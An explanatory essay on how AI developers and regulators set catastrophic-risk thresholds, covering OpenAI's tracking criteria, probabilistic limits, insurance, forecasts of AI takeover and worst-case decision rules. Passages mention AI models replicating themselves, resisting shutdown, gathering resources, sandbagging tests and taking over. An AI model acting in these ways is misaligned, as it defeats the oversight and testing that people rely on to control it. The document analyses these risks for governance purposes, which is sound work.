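A company can use a checklist at an earlier stage, to decide which dangers it will look for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely. OpenAI tests for these before each major release and prepares safeguards for the point at which a model crosses a set level. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

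- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible scenario in this area would cause severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker by using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI.
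- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even the low ends of those ranges are about 40 times California's minimum for casualties and 200 times its minimum for economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet California's threshold for catastrophe but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI set its threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers smaller harms.

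The last criterion treats rare catastrophes better than most of the definitions so far, because irreversible harms satisfy it even if they build slowly. But in the early years of a gradual loss of human control, people could still reverse course, so an assessor might decide that the harm was neither immediate nor irremediable, and might change that judgment only when it was too late to be useful.

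### Which catastrophes fail "measurable"?

OpenAI has a practical reason to require that risks be measurable. It attaches safeguards to levels of capability, and without a test it can't tell when a model has reached a given level. But how well researchers can measure a danger has little to do with how large it is.

If the criterion required methods that experts agree on, it might exclude almost everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, observes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement or even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. OpenAI applies a looser standard, since it tracks three areas from that list: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company only needs to be able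 to construct a reasonable test of its own.

Two serious dangers still don't meet every criterion. One is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources. OpenAI thinks its account of how this would lead to severe harm is too immature to justify tracking it. The other is nuclear weapons, which nobody can fully study without access to classified information. OpenAI also points to physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, so the risk might look small even with a perfect test. But because OpenAI requires a risk to meet every criterion, the potential for millions of deaths can't make up for a nuclear risk being hard to measure, as it could if OpenAI added up scores.

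OpenAI can designate capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm as "Research Categories". It studies these, tries to develop better tests, and may move them to the tracked list later. They include nuclear and radiological threats, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

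Another research category is sandbagging, which means performing differently in a test than in real use. It threatens the measurability criterion itself, because a model that can hide its abilities makes every other dangerous capability harder to measure. A checklist is therefore least reliable for the models that most need one. OpenAI suggests finding tests that overcome the problem, or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. The second option suits a rare catastrophe better because it doesn't treat a lack of good evidence as evidence of safety.

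Research categories make the checklist much less strict, because a risk that fails a criterion gets further study instead of being neglected. Some of these categories also affect releases. For example, if a model has reached a high level in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment because of the possible link with long-range autonomy. But research categories don't have their own limits at which the company must stop.

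### Which catastrophes fail "net new"?

The net-new criterion keeps attention on dangers that frontier AI creates, but it can exclude an old danger that AI makes more likely. Suppose a nuclear war would kill a billion people, and AI systems that analyse early-warning data raised its annual chance from 1% to 2%. This would add 10 million expected deaths a year, yet the criterion could exclude the increase because states were able to start a nuclear war long before 2021.

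Whether an outcome counts as net new depends heavily on how the assessor describes it. States could make biological weapons long before frontier AI, so "a biological attack" isn't net new. "A biological attack by people with only basic training" may be, and OpenAI's wording allows this description because it refers to the kind of attacker and the cost as well as the scale. The nuclear case could also qualify if the assessor described it as "a war that starts because of an AI system's error". This gives assessors considerable freedom to reach the answer they prefer.

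The fixed date is a strength because a dangerous ability still counts as new after a competitor has released it. This avoids the moving baselines that weaken many judgements of marginal risk.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025

OpenAI introduced the five criteria and revised its list of tracked areas in the second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a research category. The company also split up the tracked area "Model Autonomy", moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to research and keeping AI self-improvement on the tracked list. It kept self-improvement there because a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities seemed plausible, new and possibly irremediable.

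OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, explaining that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. The company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may be worthwhile, but none requires the company to hold back a model that becomes extremely persuasive.

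The severity floor was decisive in this case because it is measured in deaths, grave injuries and money. A model that helped someone overturn a democracy without violence could fall below it, no matter how many people were affected or how long the result lasted.

### Two definitions at the same company

Persuasion returned in May 2026 as harmful manipulation in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework also covers cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, the other three risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. But because the Code names the risk, the company can't drop it for failing a criterion.

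In this framework, systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models. One example is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The wording is close to California's, with two differences. First, OpenAI's casualty figure counts deaths but not serious injuries, so an incident with 40 deaths and 1,000 serious injuries would meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. Second, OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including", so the definition could also cover severe harms that don't fit them, such as a slow catastrophe with no single incident.

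OpenAI continues to use the *Preparedness Framework* alongside the new one, and acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that kills 300 people can therefore be a systemic risk under one policy and fall below the severity floor of the other. The policies can differ in this way because OpenAI wrote one to satisfy regulators and the other to manage the risks it considers most serious. Anyone outside the company who reads that a risk is "severe" has to check which policy's definition applies.

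The newer framework also includes a useful correction for checklists. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. If an assessor counted every doubtful condition as met, and so wrongly rejected each condition only 2% of the time, a risk that met all five conditions would pass about 90% of the time instead of 59%. This would also cause more false alarms, which is a reason to reserve it for irreversible harms.

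Anthropic avoids the problem of the floor in its own safety policy by using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a statutory number. Extinction and 51 casualties don't have to be in the same category, and a permanent loss of self-government can count even if nobody dies. But an outsider can't easily show that Anthropic has applied the term wrongly. Careful readers could disagree about whether 500 deaths are catastrophic, and the company would decide. Anthropic used California's numbers in its draft bill, where a judge would have to apply the definition.

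## Can a threshold be stated as a probability of a given harm?

California's "foreseeable and material" test includes no figure for probability. Regulators of rockets, nuclear plants and dangerous cargo often set one.

The simplest figure is a limit on expected harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial rocket launches, limits the expected number of public casualties per launch. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the agency used to allow 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three together, so 10,000 launches at the limit would cause one casualty on average. The total allowed barely changed, but an operator can now accept a little more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from gas.

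A limit on expected harm doesn't distinguish between a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person and a one-in-10-million chance of hurting 1,000. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for individuals and for groups. A common limit for an individual is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk below that level as "broadly acceptable" and sets an upper limit of one in 10,000. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

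### Curves for accidents that kill many people

For groups, regulators often draw a curve. For each number of deaths *N*, it gives *F*, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A typical formula is:

*F* = *C* / *N*^*a*

*C* sets the overall strictness and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths increase. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if *a* is 1, and 100 times as rare if *a* is 2. The Dutch nuclear regulator sets *a* to 2, so it accepts a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

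An exponent of 1 is roughly neutral between small and large accidents. If an activity's risks followed that curve exactly, accidents that killed between 10 and 100 people would cause as many expected deaths as those that killed between 1,000 and 10,000. With an exponent of 2, the larger accidents would cause a hundredth as many as the smaller ones. A regulator who chooses 2 therefore gives large accidents extra weight.

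Regulators differ enormously on how strict to be. For 1,000 deaths, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are one in a billion and one in 100 billion, 100,000 times as strict. Part of the gap may arise because a limit that covers more activities or more kinds of accident has to be looser. Still, anyone copying a limit from another industry has a wide range to choose from.

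Regulators drew these curves for accidents at a site or on a transport route. Here is what happens if someone extends the looser British figure to much larger disasters:

| Deaths | Highest acceptable annual probability if *a* = 1 | If *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

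The curve has no top band, so unlike a severity score that stops at 5, it distinguishes a million deaths from a billion. However, it is difficult to show that the risk is below the limit.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

No one can tell from experience whether the annual probability of a catastrophe is below one in 10 billion. To be 95% confident, an observer would need about 30 billion years without a catastrophe, more than twice the age of the universe. The figure therefore has to come from an argument, which may be wrong.

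Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose that probability is one in 10 billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about one in a million, or 10,000 times the reported figure.

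Almost all of this comes from the second term, so claiming an even lower probability makes almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. With the same two one-in-1,000 chances, the risk is still about one in a million.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had errors.

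Ord and colleagues also divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. If the probabilities of these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path using a very well-tested theory of gravity, but there is no comparably reliable theory for arguing that a new AI model won't seek power, so the first probability could be far lower for that argument.

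Doubt about an argument could lower a mid-range risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the argument puts the risk at one in 10 billion, almost any other estimate is higher. Another objection is that no argument could ever pass, since any of them might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments help. Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, would all be flawed only one time in a billion. If the chance of disaster in that case were one in 1,000, the second term would be one in a trillion. For AI, though, the arguments often rest on the same tests of the same model, so a model that behaved differently during testing could invalidate all three.

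The hardest number to supply is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, because it depends on what someone believed beforehand. A sceptic might say one in a million and an alarmed researcher one in ten. If both read the same safety report and put the chance of a flaw in its argument at one in 1,000, the sceptic would estimate the risk of disaster at about one in a billion and the researcher at about one in 10,000.

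Very strict limits therefore work badly for AI. If a regulator enforced a limit of one in 10 billion without relying on the developer's own calculation, no developer could show that it complied, and the limit would amount to a ban. If the regulator accepted that calculation, the limit would mostly reward developers for sounding confident in their numbers. The chance of a flawed argument matters much less for looser limits. If the reported risk is 1%, and there is a 10% chance that the argument behind it is flawed and a 5% chance of disaster in that case, the total risk is 1.4%.

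### The case for using risk thresholds anyway

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, but still think companies should write down how much risk they will accept. A company that releases a model accepts some probability of harm whether or not it has chosen a number. A stated limit can be compared with the level of risk society would tolerate, and it commits the company to act on its estimates.

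A limit on risk also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. If the company expresses both cyber and biological risk in expected deaths or dollars, it can apply the same limit to both, whereas two capability thresholds that look equally strict might allow very different amounts of harm. A limit on risk also doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can switch to better ones as they appear.

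Koessler and colleagues would use these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company chooses an acceptable level of risk, models how an AI's abilities could lead to the harm, and works out what level of ability would exceed the limit. Suppose it accepts at most a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. It estimates that 20 groups a year will attempt one, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The capability threshold is then the level at which a model would raise each group's chance to five in a million, because 20 × 5 in a million is one in 10,000. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from using the model, the company could allow a model that raised the other two groups' chances to about 41 in a million each.

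The result also depends heavily on the inputs. If 200 groups were trying, the risk would exceed the limit even without AI. For dangers that already exist, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the increase in risk from AI. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

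Before a release, a company could also compare its risk estimate directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues would not let this comparison alone decide whether to release while estimates are this poor. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might instead have to inform its board or a regulator, or commission further tests from outsiders. Koessler and colleagues would also leave a larger safety margin for irreversible harms.

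Apart from the poor quality of risk estimates, the strongest argument Koessler and colleagues give against their own proposal is that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different assessor judge how much a model helps with each step of a biological attack: planning it, obtaining the agent, producing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No single assessor then knows which answer would bring the total under the limit. Regulators can also make their own estimates, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits too, because the public bears most of the harm.

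### Quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to produce the estimates that such limits need, and cybercrime is the most developed case. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The lead authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit. Each model multiplies four factors:

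Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because such a formula multiplies its factors, modest increases in each can greatly raise the total. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million a year.

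To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked what an attacker could do with a model that solves security test problems of a given difficulty. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, which were the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles. The team then drew thousands of random values from the ranges by computer to produce a distribution of total damage.

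In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage. It reduced expected damage in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave ranges that were too narrow.

The uncertainty is large even for this familiar kind of crime. For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The average of the human distribution was also higher than at least three-quarters of its values. This happens when a few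 very bad possibilities dominate the average. If nine of ten equally likely estimates are $10 million and the other is $1 billion, the average is $109 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see which factor they disagree about, which is harder with a word like "moderate". Their risk models also measure economic damage from recognisable crimes, so even perfect versions would be little help in assessing the risk from an AI model that escapes human control.

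*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for assessing a wider range of dangers. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record their assumptions. Because there is too little data for exact probabilities, they place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They then combine the results in a report card.

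Broad bands show the uncertainty in an estimate better than a single figure does, but they make a limit harder to apply. If the annual probability is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and the harm is between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, expected deaths are anywhere from 1 to 100 a year. A limit of ten would fall within that range, so the regulator would have to decide whether to judge the risk by the top of the range. That is the cautious choice and probably the right one for irreversible harm, although it gives developers a reason to report narrow ranges.

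*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn descriptive thresholds into probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. It is unclear whether one large network should cover every threshold or each threshold should have its own.

Jackson and colleagues, who compared this proposal with SaferAI's, identify two problems that matter particularly for rare catastrophes. First, a model covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so its total may be a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a limit, but not that it is below one. Second, nobody can check the model's predictions against catastrophes that haven't happened. Most current models also assume that their factors are independent. If an attack has three steps with a 10% chance each, it has a 0.1% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but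 a 10% chance if one underlying ability determines all three, so that they succeed or fail together.

### What insurers can price

Some researchers hope that insurance premiums could serve as a measure of AI risk, because insurers specialize in estimating probabilities and lose money if they are wrong. If a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the annual premium has to cover $10 million of expected loss, plus the insurer's costs and capital. A developer that made its model safer could pay a lower premium.

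*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring something, including that losses are independent of one another and that the largest possible loss is limited. A rare catastrophe meets neither of these two conditions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could bear an AI catastrophe that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but a collapse of critical infrastructure would be almost uninsurable. For losses above what insurers can bear, there is no premium to indicate the risk because nobody offers the policy, and after an extinction there would be no one to make a claim.

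*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that even crude premiums could help, because developers now have reasons to play down future catastrophes. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones can't reward care through the premium, but it can still make the whole activity more expensive and refuse cover to developers that don't adopt certain safeguards.

The US government already asks insurers to estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the Treasury sends insurers a hypothetical terrorist attack scenario each year and requires all but the smallest to calculate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario,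 an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs only $4–7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar one for AI.

This would be an easy way to improve the estimate of severity, but not of probability, because the insurers assume that the attack has happened. A loss of $240 billion amounts to an expected loss of $24 million a year if its annual probability is one in 10,000, but only $240,000 if it is one in a million.

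### Is an AI catastrophe improbable?

Estimates of the probability of the worst outcomes rely almost entirely on expert judgement, and experts disagree by factors of hundreds or thousands. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 3% among specialists. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5%.

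Some recent estimates are far higher. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI models, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Speaking as a private citizen that November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

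These figures don't all describe the same event. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his 10% is not a probability of extinction. To compare the estimates, suppose that one takeover in ten would kill everyone. The table spreads the two tournament forecasts evenly over 78 years. It compares all three estimates with the British limit of one in 10,000 a year for an individual's risk of death, and with the extended curve's limit of one in 10 billion for a billion deaths.

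| Estimate | Annual risk of extinction | Compared with the individual limit | Compared with the extended curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.005% | Half | 500,000 times |
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.04% | 4 times | 4 million times |
| Christiano, if one takeover in ten kills everyone | 1% | 100 times | 100 million times |

Even the most optimistic group's estimate is far above the limit on the extended curve, so the disagreement doesn't change the result there. Under the individual limit, the result depends on which estimate is used. The superforecasters' estimate falls in the range where an operator must keep reducing the risk if it reasonably can, while the other two fall in the unacceptable range.

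The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. The ordinary average of the three is about 0.35% a year, and replacing the two lower ones with zero would hardly change it. The geometric mean, which gives each estimate equal influence on the order of magnitude, is about 0.06%. Both exceed the individual limit, but the ordinary average is about six times the geometric mean.

The probability also depends on what people do. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). If the risk is the same each year, that is about 21% a year, or twice his overall estimate for the next year. A developer that reports a low risk because it expects everyone to be careful should also report what the risk would be if they weren't. Otherwise people could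 see the low estimate and drop the precautions it depends on.

### Fat tails

Expected harm depends heavily on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If they do so slowly, the distribution has a fat tail. The formula for the curves can describe this too, if *F* is now the actual frequency of disasters and not a limit. Suppose that AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people have an annual probability of one in 10,000, and that the worst possible disaster kills all 8 billion:

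| Exponent *a* | Expected deaths a year from these disasters | Share from disasters that kill a billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | About a millionth |
| 1 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 570 | 82% |

The chance of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people is the same in every row, yet expected deaths vary by a factor of almost 3,000. A regulator that had records only of small accidents would struggle to tell the rows apart. With the fattest tail, most of the expected harm comes from events that nobody has seen.

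In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman explained how rare catastrophes can undermine cost-benefit analysis. Scientists have little data on extreme warming, and when people have to learn how variable something is from limited data, their predictions have fat tails even if the thing itself doesn't. If the loss also grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero, the expected loss is infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

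William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result needs both a sufficiently fat tail and an unlimited loss, and that societies don't pay almost unlimited amounts to avoid small chances of disaster. Weitzman considered capping the loss, which removes the infinity but makes the answer depend strongly on the cap. For AI, the cap is 8 billion deaths if only living people count, and more than 10,000 times higher if the 100 trillion future people in the earlier example also count. An analyst who reports expected harm without stating the cap omits one of the most important assumptions.

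### When tiny probabilities dominate

Maximising expected value can lead to strange choices even when no outcome has infinite value. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 100 lives on average. A regulator who maximised expected lives saved would choose that chance over saving 99 people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In a well-known version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

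One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy middle-aged man doesn't worry about dying in the next day. The cutoff has to apply to the total risk, because otherwise an assessor could divide any risk into parts small enough to ignore. With a cutoff of one in a million, for example, an assessor could dismiss 10,000 separate routes to catastrophe that each had a probability of one in 2 million, even though their combined probability is about 0.5%.

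Another option is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being. Very small probabilities of extreme harm then can't dominate the assessment, but outcomes near the cap count as almost equally bad, so the regulator would accept many more deaths in a catastrophe to make it slightly less likely. A third is to give less credence to claims of larger harms. This works well against the mugger, who has no evidence and can invent any number, but less well for a catastrophe with a known mechanism.

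Some philosophers think every way of weighing tiny probabilities of vast outcomes has a serious drawback. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that a theory must either recommend giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, recommend turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson has defended the first option because he finds the alternatives worse.

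Most of this debate concerns chances far smaller than those forecasters give for AI. An annual risk of 0.04% is four times the expected casualties that the US allows for a rocket launch, and that limit isn't considered fanatical. But the chance that a single safeguard will prevent the catastrophe can be tiny. If an extra audit removed a ten-thousandth of that 0.04%, it would have a one-in-25-million chance of preventing extinction in a given year and would save 320 lives on average. A regulator who ignored every chance below one in a million would skip that audit and every other audit with the same effect, even if 10,000 of them together would remove the whole risk.

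## When should a threshold be set by the worst case?

A regulator who distrusts tiny probabilities could ignore probability and judge each option by its worst case, using one of two standard rules. Under maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result of the chosen option and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances.

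Suppose a developer can release a new model to everyone, restrict it to a few vetted users, or delay it. Nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The payoffs, in any unit of benefit, are:

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Restrict | 6 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin favours delay, because delay has no bad outcome in this table. Minimax regret favours restriction, because restriction never falls more than 8 short of the best result, whereas delay gives up a benefit of 10 if the model is safe. A developer maximising expected value would need to know the chance that the model is dangerous. It would deploy the model if that chance was below about 4%, restrict it between 4% and 43%, and delay above that.

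Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. If restriction gained a million when the model was safe and lost 0.1 when it was dangerous, maximin would still select delay. Minimax regret avoids this, but its result can depend on options that nobody chooses. If a law banned full release, the best result from a safe model would fall from 10 to 6. The largest regret would then be 6 for delay and still 8 for restriction. The developer would switch from restriction to delay, even though the outcomes of both options were unchanged.

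A worst-case threshold can be less demanding than maximin. A regulator who rejected any option with a possible loss above 50 would rule out full release but let the developer choose between the other two options.

### When is it reasonable to ignore probability?

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who can't assign precise probabilities should act as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 10%. At 10%, the expected value is −1 for full release, 4.6 for restriction and 0 for delay, so a cautious developer would restrict the model. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, a cautious developer would assume the model was certainly dangerous and delay, as under maximin. Maximin therefore suits a developer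 who knows almost nothing about the probability, and it becomes harder to justify as evidence narrows the range.

The other reason is risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probability is known. At a 3% chance of danger, full release has a higher expected value than restriction (6.7 compared with 5.6). A developer who gave the dangerous case double weight would treat the 3% as 6% and restrict the model. Risk avoidance therefore justifies more caution than maximizing expected value would, but the developer still has to know the probability.

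The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a just society, but he considered it a poor rule for most decisions. He thought it made sense under three conditions:

- The decision-makers have little or no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees them.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

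The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who followed maximin could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Rawls's conditions for using maximin exclude that case, since people know roughly how dangerous streets are and often care a good deal about getting across.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend what he called a core precautionary principle. Critics had complained that precaution was either too vague to guide anyone or so strict that it would forbid almost everything. Gardiner replied that maximin is a reasonable form of precaution when the three conditions hold, and that the strict versions go wrong by applying it when they don't. He also required the outcomes to be realistic. *There is no core to precaution* disputes his claim that this principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that no single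 rule can capture precaution. It argues that a collection of practices from navigation is a better match. For example, a ship's crew might slow down in fog and post a lookout without comparing the worst outcomes of different routes.

Losing control of an advanced AI system fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well. Forecasts of its probability differ by factors of hundreds, and few people could accept the worst outcome. The condition that people care little about further gains is more doubtful. Someone with an incurable disease may care very much whether AI speeds up the search for a drug, even if a healthy regulator would be willing to wait.

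### Versions of the precautionary principle

Governments usually express this kind of caution through the precautionary principle, which the EU's Code of Practice mentions in its recitals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a well-known version from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

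About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. It sets no minimum severity of harm and no limit on cost, so it would apply to a chatbot that might keep people up too late as well as to a model that might escape human control.

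Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a narrower rule of taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay without justification because the costs of precaution come now and the benefits much later. Third, risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where they can't.

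Only the last of these supports a rule that ignores probability. The other two are reasons to take expected value more seriously. At a 5% chance of danger, the developer in the table should restrict the model even on an ordinary expected-value calculation (5.3 for restricting, compared with 4.5 for full release). A developer who released it anyway because 5% felt small would be making the first mistake Sunstein describes. His rule therefore often leads to the same decision as a correct calculation of expected harm. He has a separate principle for irreversible harm, based on option value.

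### The "reasonable worst case" in the UK

Emergency planners can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious risks to the country, describes a "reasonable worst case" for most of them. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the reasonable worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. The government puts the chance of this at 5–25% within five years.

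Officials also need a cut-off for which risks to include. An earlier guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, sets it at a probability of at least one in 100,000 in the next year. An attack can qualify without a probability if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable. The guide misprints the cut-off as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, so an official who used the percentage would have included risks up to 100 times less likely than intended.

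Risks below the cut-off go "under review", meaning officials may reconsider them later. Risks can also go under review because a likelier risk would have similar consequences, or because there isn't enough evidence to assess them. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an event that killed all of the UK's roughly 69 million people would be under review, although it amounts to about 69 expected deaths a year. A one-in-1,000 annual chance of an accident that killed 100 people would pass the probability test, with 0.1 expected deaths a year.

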